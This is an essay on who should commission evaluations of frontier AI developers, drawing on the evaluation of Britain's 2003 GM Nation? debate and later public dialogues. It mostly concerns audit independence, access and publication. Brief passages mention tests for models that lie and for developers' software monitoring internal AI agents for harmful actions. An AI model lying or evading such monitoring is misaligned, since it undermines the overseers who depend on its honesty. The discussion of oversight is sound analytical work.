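# Who should commission evaluations of AI developers: sponsors, independent auditors or participants

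## The parties to an evaluation and the powers a commissioner holds

An evaluation is an organised judgement of how well a product, an organisation or an event did what people expected of it. Somebody has to choose the evaluator, agree on what the evaluator will examine, fund the work and arrange access. These arrangements have become a matter of public policy for frontier AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. If such a company says its models are safe and wants an outsider to check the claim, who should hire the outsider?

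In the United States at the end of 2026, AI companies mostly commission their own evaluations. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. The accord has no legal weight, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, and it does not specify how the reviews should work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

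A regulator could hire the evaluator instead, or a fund that the companies do not govern, or the people who use AI systems and live with their effects. Researchers faced the same choice two decades earlier when evaluating participation exercises, which are organised processes in which the public takes part in a decision or debate, such as a citizens' assembly. In *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005) drew on their evaluation of GM Nation?, a British public debate on genetically modified crops held in 2003. They concluded that the body behind an exercise should probably provide for its evaluation at the outset, and should make sure that the process is fair to everyone, including itself. They also warned that too much interference from that body risks biasing the result. Whether this advice suits evaluations of AI developers depends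 partly on what a commissioner can decide.

### Who the parties are

*A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (Rowe and Frewer, 2005) defines the sponsor as the party that commissions an exercise and the organiser as the party that conducts it. One body may do both. The sponsor is usually a government department or a regulator, though representatives of the public sometimes take the role. Participants are the people who take part in the exercise.

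With an AI model, the sponsor is usually the developer, which both pays for the work and carries it out, so there is no separate organiser. "Participant" has a broader meaning here and covers people who use the system, work on it or are affected by it. The evaluator is the person or organisation that makes the assessment. An audit is an evaluation that checks claims or practices against stated criteria, using non-public information where needed, and the organisation being examined is called the auditee.

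To commission an evaluation is to make it happen by choosing the evaluator and agreeing on the scope. The commissioner usually also pays, but the steering board of GM Nation? appointed its evaluators without having a budget to pay them. A sponsor can commission an exercise without commissioning an evaluation of it.

Independence means freedom from ties or pressures that could distort an evaluator's methods, findings or publication. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding test. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and report without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computing power and other resources. They must also have the means to run and repeat their tests, and enough institutional continuity to keep going. An evaluator that may publish anything still fails this test if it depends on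 computing credits that a supplier can cancel.

### Six powers

Commissioning an evaluation can be divided into six powers: choosing the evaluator, paying, setting the criteria, granting access, correcting drafts and controlling publication. One body often holds all six, but a sponsor can give up one and keep the others. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays, what reaches the public and how the results are interpreted.

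The party that chooses an evaluator usually also pays for the work, but different parties can hold these two powers. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access close to that of an employee, and will fund the work directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the company was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would spend their own money. Anthropic would still decide which nonprofits to admit, and a company that chooses among unpaid evaluators can pass over those it expects to be harsh. Kalkar and colleagues describe the reverse arrangement in British financial regulation, where the regulator can appoint a "skilled person" to review a firm at the firm's expense.

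Whoever sets the criteria for success can decide much of an evaluation's verdict before the evaluator starts work. Rowe and colleagues used the steering board's objectives, a general framework from the academic literature, and standards they inferred from participants' comments. These criteria differed; many participants, for example, judged the debate by whether they had learnt anything, which neither the board's objectives nor the framework specifically included. Several of the board's objectives, such as running an "innovative" debate, were almost impossible to measure.

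Contributing to an evaluation does not give a party this power. Adan and colleagues distinguish framework authority, the power to set the rules (what counts as harm, which metrics to use and how to analyse results), from content authority, the power to supply tasks, data or languages within a framework that others have set. Their example is a 2025 joint test of AI agents by an international network of government AI safety institutes. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili, and co-authored the report. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing and analysis, and the published record shows no Kenyan role in running the models.

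Access covers what an evaluator may see, for how long and on what terms. In a participation exercise, it may mean a seat at the meetings, permission to hand out questionnaires, and the minutes of the meetings where the sponsor decided whom to invite. At an AI developer, it may range from sending prompts to a model through an external interface to reading internal logs and interviewing staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators see what employees doing comparable risk work can see, and that the developer give reasons whenever it refuses a request.

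Adan and colleagues examined twelve publicly documented African AI evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled the design of a test, but not the computing power, data, funding and model access behind it, were never more than partly independent. Twelve projects are too few to establish how common the problem is, but they show how it arises. Access dependence creates a further pressure, because an evaluator who will need the company's cooperation next year has a reason to be gentle this year, even if no money changes hands. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of the Kalkar paper who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". She has a professional stake in the question, but the incentive is clear without her testimony.

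Letting a sponsor read a draft can help catch the evaluator's mistakes and identify trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies get structured opportunities to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues add a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction matters to the findings. If the sponsor must approve the report rather than just comment on it, it can bargain over the report's emphasis and tone, which is a problem.

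Whoever controls publication decides who learns the result, when, and in how much detail. Even an evaluator with complete freedom of method is of little use to outsiders if the report is not published. Charnock and colleagues list the options for an embedded assessment: no disclosure, a bare statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Kalkar and colleagues propose different versions for different readers, with the full record going to the company and an oversight body, and a public statement giving the scope, overall result and limitations.

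The table below shows who would typically hold each power under three arrangements. An "independent" commissioner is one that is neither the sponsor nor a participant, such as a regulator or a separately governed fund. Actual cases often combine these arrangements.

| Power | Sponsor commissions | Independent body commissions | Participants commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evaluator | Sponsor | Independent body | Participants or a group acting for them |
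| Paying | Sponsor | Independent body, perhaps from a levy on sponsors | Participants, donors or research funders |
| Setting the criteria | Sponsor, in negotiation with the evaluator | Independent body or a standards organisation | Participants, with the evaluator |
| Granting access | Sponsor | Sponsor, under a legal duty or an agreement | Sponsor, if willing; otherwise public material only |
| Correcting drafts | Sponsor, sometimes with a right of approval | Sponsor, on facts and secrets only | Participants; the sponsor if they invite it |
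| Controlling publication | Sponsor, unless the contract gives it to the evaluator | Independent body or evaluator | Participants or evaluator |

The sponsor holds the power of access in all three columns. A law can oblige a company to open its systems, but the company still controls them and knows what there is to ask for. Rowe and colleagues object that evaluations outside the sponsor's control, including those that participants pay for, may favour their backers and may also go wrong because the evaluator knows too little about the sponsor's motives and the exercise itself. Of these two problems, only the bias comes from who commissioned the work. A duty to disclose could reduce the evaluator's ignorance, which comes from lack of access, whoever does the hiring. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority to rule on disputed requests for information. They would also let an evaluator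 return a finding of insufficient evidence, so that a company gains nothing by withholding material.

### Models, companies and participation exercises

People use "evaluation" for different jobs, and how much each of the six powers matters depends on the job. Evaluating a model typically means giving it questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some tests measure the model's capabilities, for example in hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying. An evaluator can do much of this remotely, given enough time and an interface to the right version of the model.

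Auditors of a company check whether it does what it says it does. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or an organisation. Their frontier AI audit does both, using non-public information. They argue that risk arises from digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices acting together, so even a rigorous test of a model on its own can give the wrong impression of the company. For example, if a developer uses software to monitor its internal AI agents, an auditor would want to know whether the software catches harmful actions and whether anyone on the staff reviews its alarms. The auditor cannot learn this by prompting the public model. The auditee's power over access therefore matters far more in an audit than in a model test.

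Evaluators of a participation exercise judge both the event and its results. They ask whether the participants were broadly representative of the affected public and had enough time and information, and whether policy changed as a result. The evidence on policy may arrive months or years later, while some of the evidence on fairness dates from before the public was involved. Rowe and colleagues point out that to judge fairness, an evaluator arguably needs to see the sponsor's early discussions about whom to recruit and what to expect of them. An evaluator who starts after those discussions may find that nobody recorded them.

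### How far the comparison carries

In evaluations of both public debates and AI, the sponsor controls access and is also being judged. Rowe and colleagues write that "it is the sponsor that wields most power", and that an evaluator who wants the commission may have to work in a way they would not have chosen. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Both fields also lack settled measures. Evaluators of public debates had few validated instruments in 2005, and the AI evaluators who spoke to NPR in 2026 doubted that their results reveal much about behaviour outside the test. Without an agreed standard, an evaluator is less able to defend a method when the sponsor objects to it.

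The comparison is weaker on commercial interests, because a ministry that runs a poor public debate risks embarrassment, while a developer sells a product and has competitors. Two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI worry that embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. Information that a company regards as a trade secret can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk, which makes abuse of the power to redact harder to spot. But competition can also encourage developers to accept outside scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits would let careful developers stand out from rivals who spend less but make the same claims. The developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), says that outside assessments may help to build confidence in safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate", a qualifier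 that leaves much to the firms' discretion.

A larger difficulty is that most people affected by AI never took part in any exercise. Rowe and colleagues could give a questionnaire to the people in the room, but nobody has a list of the job applicants a given model has screened, and many of them will not know that it did. "Participant commissioning" for AI therefore requires first deciding who may speak for the rest. Public debates have a milder form of this problem. For example, those who attended GM Nation? were more hostile to genetically modified food than the British public as a whole.

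The main phase of GM Nation? lasted six weeks, so advice to provide for evaluation "at the outset" had a clear meaning. AI developers, by contrast, change their models constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. To stay current, an evaluator has to keep asking the same company for access.

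## The 2003 British debate on genetically modified crops and its evaluation

The GM Nation? debate followed a dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops that expert advice had failed to settle. In the late 1990s British supermarkets withdrew GM foods, activists destroyed trial crops, and scientists argued in public about the safety of GM potatoes. In 2001 the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, a government advisory body with members from several sides of the dispute, called for a wide public debate on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. Ministers agreed in July 2002. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues recount in *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (2006) that ministers also pledged to consider the views of both lay people and expert advisers.

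The government sponsored the debate but left its oversight to a Steering Board of Commission members and co-opted outsiders. The main contractor was the Central Office of Information, a government agency. The Board's members held views from across the range of opinion on GM farming, but not everyone accepted that it was independent. In January 2003 Baroness Miller of Chilthorne Domer complained in the House of Lords that the environment department's head of communications sat on it (UK Parliament, 2003). Rowe and colleagues generally treat the Board as the sponsor because it was the body they dealt with.

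The organisers began in November 2002 with nine preliminary workshops of 16 to 20 people each. Eight were for members of the public who were not actively involved in the issue, and one was for people who were. The main phase ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. About 1,000 people attended six national meetings. Councils and other large organisations hosted about 40 more meetings, and local groups held an estimated 600. Anyone could attend the national meetings, so the organisers also recruited 77 people, who roughly reflected the population, into ten closed groups as a check on the views of people who had selected themselves. Each group met twice, and its members spent the two weeks in between looking into GM and keeping diaries. The Board based its conclusions on reports from the meetings and groups, letters and emails, and 36,553 feedback questionnaires.

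### An appointment by letter

The evaluators volunteered. Several of them had followed the Commission's work for about 18 months, and in August 2002 they wrote offering to evaluate the debate. The Board's chair later said publicly that the government had shown no enthusiasm for evaluating the debate itself. In September the Board asked the academics for a detailed proposal, then appointed them through an exchange of letters that later appeared on the debate's website. Rowe and colleagues write that competitive tendering would have suited a publicly accountable process better, but the Board could not invite tenders for work it could not pay for.

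The Leverhulme Trust, a charity, and the Economic and Social Research Council, which distributes public research money, funded the evaluation. The powers of a commissioner were therefore divided. The Board chose the evaluators, who were the only candidates, and controlled access together with its contractors. The evaluators chose their own methods and published their report on the University of East Anglia's website.

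The core team had six members, and more than 20 people helped to collect data. Rowe and colleagues put the direct cost of the evaluation at about £175,000 up to their main report in February 2004, including a national opinion survey. That is more than a quarter of the debate's official cost of £650,000. They prefer a figure of 15–20%, because they assume that the debate really cost about £1 million if the Board members' time and the work of local organisers are included. Few sponsors will find academics who bring that much money with them, so a sponsor that wants an evaluation on this scale has to budget a substantial sum before the exercise begins. The team say that more money would have solved some of their remaining logistical problems.

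### What late appointment cost

Although the team made their offer ten months before the main phase opened, the Board had already spent much time discussing the debate's purpose and how to run it, without the evaluators. The Board discussed a draft list of objectives a week before the first workshop on 14 November. The evaluators still did not have the final list when the workshop met, so they had to start observing the debate before they knew what its sponsor wanted it to achieve.

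The contractors were uneasy because they had taken on the work with fairly general briefs, then learnt that academics would scrutinise them against criteria nobody had explained. After some difficult negotiations, they accepted only one observer at each event. They allowed none at the workshop for people already active on GM, because they feared a stranger would unsettle a delicate meeting, so the evaluators had to rely on tape recordings. The evaluators negotiated access to only two of the ten closed groups. They were invited to a third at the last minute, but nobody was free to go.

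The evaluators gave questionnaires to the closed groups but watched only a fifth of their discussions. This was a serious gap, because one of the most contested claims in the debate rested on those discussions. According to Open University course material, the debate's official report used the closed groups to argue that the general public was not "a completely different audience" from an activist minority. Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed the report's key conclusions in a letter to *Nature*.

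Access to participants also shaped the questionnaires. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues explain in *Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises* (2008) that the national meetings lasted several hours, and the organisers did not want to burden tired people with a long form at the end. The team settled for a short form at the meetings and a longer one for participants to complete at home and post back. Fewer people returned the long form, although it was the better instrument because it asked several questions about some of the criteria and so relied less on how a person read any single question. Using both forms did let the team compare the two sets of answers as a rough check on consistency.

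Some of the gaps had causes unrelated to when the evaluators were appointed. The evaluators struggled to find out where and when local meetings would be held, but so did the organisers, and at one point a campaign group's website had the most up-to-date list. Rowe and colleagues also doubt that earlier planning would have removed every objection to observers. The evaluators lacked bargaining power and, without a detailed contract, did not feel able to press harder for information. The Board was caught between their requests and the contractors' reservations.

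The evaluators describe their access more warmly in a later book, whose opening chapter, *The origins of the debate*, mentions "unique behind-the-scenes access to virtually all aspects of the debate process". This is compatible with their earlier account. The team attended the Board's open meetings, interviewed its members and collected minutes and contractors' reports, which is more than most outsiders get, but it was excluded at the points where the contractors were most nervous. Rowe and colleagues think the friction did only minor harm to the quality of the evaluation, though they were judging their own work.

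### Three sets of criteria

The team's three standards reflected the different things people wanted from the debate. *Assessing the Impacts of Public Participation* (Abelson and Gauvin, 2006), a review for a Canadian research network, makes the general point that sponsors and taxpayers tend to ask about value for money, while participants increasingly want to know whether their involvement made any difference.

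To judge the debate by the sponsor's standard, the evaluators needed the Board to say what it wanted. After some prompting, the Board produced nine objectives, including that the public should frame the issues and that the debate should reach people "whose voice has not yet been heard". It added four indicators of success, including public awareness of the debate and whether the final report could reasonably be said to have affected the government. The indicators did not match the objectives, and some implied new ones. Some objectives were trivial, such as providing a report to the government, and others were so vague that the evaluators could comment on only a few.

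In a written answer in March 2003, the government said it would judge the debate by the opportunities it had offered people to understand the issues better and reach their own judgement (UK Parliament, 2003). The government could meet this standard without changing any policy. Asked two weeks later how the government would evaluate the debate, Lord Whitty, a junior environment minister, replied that the Board would assess the debate's success against indicators the Board itself had announced, and he did not mention the academics (UK Parliament, 2003).

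The team drew the participants' standard from open questions about what had been good and bad. It put these at the start of the long questionnaire, before any question that might suggest an answer, and looked for themes in the replies. Many people complained that almost everyone at the national meetings opposed GM, which left them nobody to argue with.

The third standard was a list of nine criteria that Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer had drawn from the academic literature in 2000. The first five in the table below are "acceptance criteria", which concern whether participants will regard an exercise as fair. The other four are "process criteria", which concern whether the organisers have designed and run it well. The right-hand column shows how many questions in the long questionnaire covered each criterion.

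| Criterion | What a good exercise needs | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Participants who are a broadly representative sample of the affected public | 1 |
| Independence | An independent and unbiased process | 4 |
| Early involvement | Public involvement as soon as value judgements become important | 1 |
| Influence | A genuine effect on policy | 2 |
| Transparency | A process in which the public can see what is going on and how decisions come about | 2 |
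| Resource accessibility | Enough resources, such as time and information, for participants to do their job | 2 |
| Task definition | A clear statement of the nature and scope of the task | 1 |
| Structured decision-making | Suitable ways of organising and displaying how decisions come about | 6 |
| Cost-effectiveness | Value for money, in some sense | None |

The evaluators renamed the "structured decision-making" criterion "structured dialogue" because the participants had no decision to make. They dropped cost-effectiveness because they considered it unclear and hard to establish, so the evaluation does little to show whether the debate was worth the money. The number of questions on each criterion depended on how easily the team could think of suitable ones, not on how important the criterion was.

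This third standard was independent of the sponsor but not neutral. Rowe was a member of the team, and Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that his presence influenced the choice, as did the shortage of alternatives and the availability of ready-made questionnaires. The team then used the data from GM Nation? to assess the framework itself, and concluded in 2008 that the criteria had some validity but did not cover everything that mattered. They reported this gap, but they had reason to hope for a good result, since evaluators can have a stake in their method even when the sponsor does not pay them.

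Rowe and colleagues prefer to fix criteria in advance, because if an evaluator decides afterwards what counted as success, anyone who dislikes the verdict can object. They compare this to a football match in which the goalposts stay invisible until the final whistle. They did not follow the rule strictly, since they worked out the participants' criteria from completed questionnaires. This was sensible, because they would have missed how much people valued learning something if they had used only criteria set in advance.

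### What the evaluators found

People enjoyed the preliminary workshops and the national meetings, and generally thought the organisers had run them fairly and competently. The questionnaire responses and the team's observations were broadly consistent on this. However, time was short. At the national meetings the organisers handed out booklets on the arguments for and against GM, but left no time to read them before the discussion began.

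The participants were not particularly representative of the public. The Board's report put opposition to GM crops at more than four in five, according to a Press Association story in GM Watch's *Debates on GM criticised* (2004). The evaluators commissioned their own survey from the polling company MORI, which interviewed 1,363 people in their homes just after the debate ended. According to Ipsos' *GM Food*, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. One figure concerns crops and the other food, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of bias. For a closer comparison, the evaluators asked the survey sample the organisers' attitude questions. *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compares the debate's 36,000 questionnaires with equivalent answers from a representative sample to look for self-selection.

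The survey supported some of the Board's findings. About 85% of those interviewed thought too little was known about the long-term health effects of GM food, and 79% wanted regulators separate from government. Nick Pidgeon, a member of the evaluation team, said these results broadly agreed with the Board's conclusions about public concern, but that outright opposition was probably lower than it had appeared in the debate.

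The evaluators could check the sponsor's headline figure with a survey because they had their own money. They could survey the public without anyone's permission, though they needed the contractors' permission to sit in on a closed group. An evaluator on a fixed fee from the Board would have had to ask for the survey as an extra, and the Board might reasonably have said it could not afford one.

Rowe and colleagues saw no clear sign that the debate's results contributed to the government's later policy on GM crops. Many participants had suspected at the time that the debate would have little influence. That it had little influence is plausible but hard to prove, since ministers may be influenced by public opinion without citing the debate, and other pressures also affected the policy.

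The evaluators also called the analysis in the Board's final report "over-hasty, under-resourced and methodologically worrying". The report came out ten weeks after the debate because of a strict government deadline. The evaluators sent their own findings to a parliamentary inquiry in a memorandum in October 2003 but did not publish a full report until February 2004, when the government was already close to a decision. Sponsors who want to use an evaluation will usually want it sooner than a careful evaluator can finish it.

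### Whether to speak up during the debate

Evaluators who follow an exercise from the inside will notice faults while the organisers can still correct them. Rowe and colleagues, who evaluated GM Nation?, deliberately gave the organisers no feedback during the debate. They argue that doing so would have meant their work was no longer an independent evaluation, and that they would have been interfering with an experiment on the basis of untested hunches. They accept that their silence may have allowed avoidable problems to persist.

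Chess (2000), in *Evaluating Environmental Public Participation*, had recommended more evaluation of the opposite kind, in which participants help to evaluate the process and the findings are used to correct it while it is still under way. People give up their evenings to attend these events, and a report that explains months later why their meeting went badly is of no use to them. Rowe and colleagues see the merit of this argument, and note that doctors may stop a trial early when a treatment clearly works, so that patients in the control group can have it too.

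An American programme offers some evidence on evaluating an exercise while it is under way. From 1996 the US Environmental Protection Agency evaluated how well it involved local people in cleaning up hazardous waste under its Superfund programme. The agency's staff designed the project with hired contractors and surveyed residents during the cleanups. *Evaluating public participation in environmental decision-making* (Charnley and Engelbert, 2005), whose co-author Engelbert worked for the agency, reports that local staff could therefore use the results immediately. But the agency at first evaluated only sites whose staff asked for it, and just four came forward. It then made participation compulsory but let its regional offices choose the sites, which Charnley and Engelbert admit introduced bias. They had only anecdotal evidence that staff found the results useful.

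Superfund cleanups took eight to twelve years on average, which leaves plenty of time to act on a survey's findings. GM Nation? moved much faster, but almost seven months passed between the first preliminary workshop and the main phase, so comments on the workshops could have reached the organisers in time. The team's presence had already affected the debate in one respect, since its questions helped to prompt the Board to write down its objectives, though the team saw little sign that the list changed anything.

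Giving feedback is risky because an evaluator who has privately advised the organisers will later judge the results of that advice. Publishing the advice when it is given and recording how the organisers responded would let readers allow for this. Rowe and colleagues do not consider such an arrangement. It would not satisfy someone who wanted to study the debate undisturbed, but most sponsors and participants care more about having a good debate.

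### The argument for the sponsor

Rowe and colleagues reach their advice to sponsors at the end of their paper, in four steps:

1. Nobody has settled what makes an exercise effective. Anyone who dislikes an evaluation can therefore dispute it, and a reluctant sponsor may take this as an excuse to skip the evaluation or ignore it.
2. A sponsor that does commission an evaluation has the power to interfere with it. Besides the risk of bias, rival groups may find out, and their accusations could undermine the whole exercise.
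3. A sponsor that commissions nothing cannot easily prevent other people from evaluating the exercise, especially once it is over.
4. Their work may be partisan or poorly informed, so the sponsor does better to provide for a fair evaluation from the start. It should be fair from every perspective, "particularly its own".

This argument appeals largely to the sponsor's self-interest. Somebody will evaluate the exercise anyway, so the sponsor may as well arrange for a well-informed evaluator to do it. That is shrewd advice for a reluctant government department, but it is an incomplete argument for having the sponsor commission the evaluation. Rowe and colleagues themselves warn that evaluators may lean towards whoever backs them, which would include a sponsor. The sponsor does have better information, but it can share that with an evaluator commissioned by someone else.

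Much also depends on how a sponsor "provides for" an evaluation. It could set aside money and guarantee access in a contract, but let others choose the evaluator and decide the final text. Or it could hire a firm it likes and ask to approve the report. The paper's conclusion covers both, although its warning about interference counts against the second. More specifically, the paper recommends making evaluation a fundamental part of the exercise, with proper contracts that set out its limits and the evaluator's access to meetings and information.

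### How well the case supports it

Others did evaluate GM Nation?, as the argument predicts. GeneWatch UK, a group that monitors genetic technology, wrote its own report on the conduct of the debate, which an archive lists as *GM Nation?*. The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee held an inquiry and published *Conduct of the GM public debate*. The committee found the debate innovative, but also "an opportunity missed", with too little money and too tight a deadline, according to a news report in GM Watch's *Government face GM debate criticism*.

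The committee's inquiry shows that evaluators outside the sponsor's control can learn a good deal about an exercise if people who were on the inside will talk to them. The committee took oral and written evidence, reported before the official evaluators did, and made some of the same criticisms. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because the official evaluators had sent the committee their memorandum. Few outside evaluators, moreover, have the standing of a parliamentary committee.

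The government reviewed the debate too. When an MP asked for an investigation into possible mismanagement by the Central Office of Information, a minister replied that the environment department, Defra, was working with the Office and the Board to see what lessons they could learn, according to UK Parliament records. The result was Defra's nine-page *The GM public debate* (2004). A joint review like this may well produce useful practical advice, but the Office, as contractor, was helping to draw the lessons from its own performance.

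The official evaluators took no money from the Board but still faced accusations of bias. GM Watch, which campaigns against GM food, objected that one of the institutions involved, the Institute of Food Research, was friendly to the technology and had close ties to a research centre that promoted it. It also disputed the survey and said other polls agreed with the debate's findings. These objections do not show that the evaluation was biased. The survey used a nationally representative quota sample, and the same evaluators had criticised the government for statements that could have undermined the debate's credibility. But GM Watch raised a fair question, because independence depends on an evaluator's ties to the subject as well as to the sponsor. An open competition would have let critics raise this question before the evaluators were appointed.

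Rowe and colleagues dismiss the anti-GM lobby's complaints as political. They also say these critics largely ignored the evaluation, and take this as a measure of how robust it was. That inference is weak, because people ignore reports for many reasons, including that the decision has effectively been made. The team did invite criticism by circulating the report widely and holding a day-long workshop in London for interested groups, but they received few detailed responses.

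The case supports the paper's practical advice well. The evaluators missed the early discussions because nobody had planned for them, and they had no contract to cite when the contractors turned them away. A sponsor could easily fix both problems.

The case gives much less support to the idea that a sponsor can safely control an evaluation. The Board did not pay these evaluators, and they were critical in public. The case doesn't show what they would have written if the Board had been paying them and approving their drafts. The sponsor's side did control access, and there the evaluators ended up with less evidence. The Board was also an unusually mild sponsor because its members included critics of GM crops, whereas a company that hires its own auditor has no such internal opposition.

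Rowe and colleagues describe one debate and one evaluation, with no comparison case in which someone else commissioned the evaluation. The Superfund project is not a suitable comparison, because it differed in almost every other respect as well. The harm from appointing the evaluators late is also hard to isolate, because they had only an exchange of letters and no formal contract. A firm contract might have got them into the closed workshop even in November, and without one they might have been turned away however early they had started.

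## How later public dialogues and citizens' assemblies arranged their evaluation

After GM Nation?, British government bodies began to plan and pay for evaluations from the start, much as Rowe and colleagues had advised. The sponsor usually still chose the evaluator. Published guidance, contracts and reports contain a good deal about the terms evaluators worked under and the obstacles they met, but much less about whether the sponsor's choice of evaluator affected the findings.

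### Independent or in-house

Involve, a British non-profit organisation that promotes public participation, helped to write an early guide for central government. Warburton, Wilson and Rainbow, in *Making a Difference*, let the sponsor decide between an independent evaluator and a member of the team running the exercise. They say that independence may be important if the evaluation has to convince outsiders, but that in-house work may be more suitable if the main aim is internal learning. Involve repeats this advice on its website, in *How can evaluation help?*

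A sponsor may not know in advance which aim will matter more. A department might plan a modest internal review and later have to defend a controversial exercise with evidence that only its own staff have collected.

In their guide, Warburton and colleagues recommend that sponsors plan the evaluation while they are still setting objectives. An evaluator can then help to make the objectives measurable and draw out unstated hopes. Early planning also matters because some results, such as better relationships, are hard to reconstruct afterwards. Warburton and colleagues count evaluation as one of the costs of an exercise, which implies that the sponsor pays. The sponsor and others comment on a draft, and the final report should be public.

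The guide's main example is Your Health, Your Care, Your Say, which the Department of Health ran in late 2005 to inform a policy paper on health and social care. It drew more than 41,000 responses, and 1,240 people attended discussion events in five towns and cities. In November, the department commissioned Diane Warburton, the guide's lead author, to evaluate it. The main event had taken place in October, but she had already been invited to observe it. The Central Office of Information, which had been the main contractor for GM Nation?, was part of the project team and had planned the participants' questionnaires. The independent evaluator therefore relied partly on data the organisers had arranged to collect.

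To reinforce her independence, the Department for Constitutional Affairs chaired a group from across government that advised on her methods and commented on drafts. Rainbow, another of the guide's authors, worked for that department, so the guide's account of the arrangement comes from people close to it.

Warburton interviewed participants, facilitators, organisers and policy makers, and waited until the policy paper was out so that she could ask about its influence. She concluded that the exercise had not met its objective of a working partnership between the public, care providers and government, but that this objective had probably been unrealistic. The Department of Health published her full report in August 2006. A sponsor can publish criticism willingly and still limit an evaluation through its scope. The scope of this one excluded the costs of the exercise, so Warburton could only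 ask interviewees whether they thought the money was well spent.

### Evaluation as a condition of funding

Sciencewise is a UK government programme that supports public dialogues on science and technology, in which members of the public discuss an issue with scientists and policy makers before the government decides what to do. Projects can receive up to 50% matched funding and the help of a specialist adviser, according to the programme's director (Weeks, 2026, *Sciencewise*). The government provides this money through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency. An independent evaluation is a condition of the funding, according to a UKRI contract notice (2025).

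The 2018 edition of Sciencewise's *The Government's Approach to Public Dialogue on Science and Technology* says that evaluation should start as early as possible and continue throughout, and that evaluators should consider the objectives and expectations of everyone taking part, not just the sponsor's. These rules address two of the main problems at GM Nation?, the late appointment of the evaluators and the narrow official objectives. They also make it harder for a reluctant sponsor to skip evaluation.

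However, they allow the sponsor to hire the evaluator. In 2022 the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) bought an evaluation of a dialogue that Sciencewise was co-funding. DHSC (2022) records a £20,400 contract with URSUS Consulting, awarded through a procedure in which the buyer chooses which suppliers to invite. A later notice, DHSC (2023), gives the contract's title as "AI Ethics Evaluation Partner". The contract cost less than an eighth as much as the GM Nation? evaluation, although that was a much larger exercise.

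UKRI's 2025 notice describes a dialogue in which UKRI held every role except evaluator. Its public engagement team commissioned the dialogue, its Sciencewise programme supported it, and UKRI hired the outside evaluator. UKRI was still using limited competition in 2026, when it hired the firm Graphic Science, according to its *Evaluation of a Sciencewise supported public dialogue*.

A notice in the European Union's tender journal, TED (2017), sets out a Sciencewise framework with separate lots for advising on dialogues, running them and evaluating them. This makes it easier to stop a firm from evaluating its own work, but it does not separate the evaluator from the government. A notice from BIS (2019), the business department, gives the department "oversight and approval of project reporting". That may cover only reports on the dialogues, but if it also covers the evaluations, the department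 could delay criticism of its own programme.

UKRI expects the contractor that manages Sciencewise to check the quality of both the dialogues and the evaluations. These checks can catch poor work, but the contractor is responsible for the dialogues, so it too has a reason to prefer favourable evaluations.

### An early contract without enough access

In September 2010 Sciencewise and the business department invited bids to evaluate *Science, Trust and Public Engagement*, a project on how public bodies govern new technologies and involve the public. They advertised for the project's contractors at the same time, as was normal for Sciencewise. The winning team, from Cardiff University, included two evaluators of GM Nation?, Gene Rowe and Tom Horlick-Jones. This time they had a contract and a budget, and Horlick-Jones soon joined the project's steering group. Yet Watermeyer, Rowe and colleagues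 (2012) write in *Review of a BIS/Sciencewise-ERC Project* that they had never had such difficulty gathering evidence.

The sponsors had planned a series of discussions with interested organisations, but the project changed almost immediately and became mostly research: a literature review, about 40 interviews, visits to two organisations and one workshop. The steering group agreed the final objectives on 11 November, and the evaluators received them on 3 December.

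The evaluators responded by making their evaluation more like a peer review. Their main criterion, which they had also used for GM Nation?, was "translation quality", or how completely and accurately a project gathers information and passes it from one stage to the next. For example, an evaluator can ask whether the literature review's findings shaped the interview questions, and whether the final report reflected what the interviewees had said. Such questions can be asked even if the project's activities change.

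The evaluators often lacked the access they needed to answer these questions. They accepted that the interviews were confidential and did not ask for the recordings. They did not observe the visits to organisations and had limited success questioning the project team about them. They could have only one observer at the workshop, which about 25 people attended. They had planned to hand out a questionnaire at the end, but had to email it five days later because of fears that it would disturb the event's intimacy, and five people replied.

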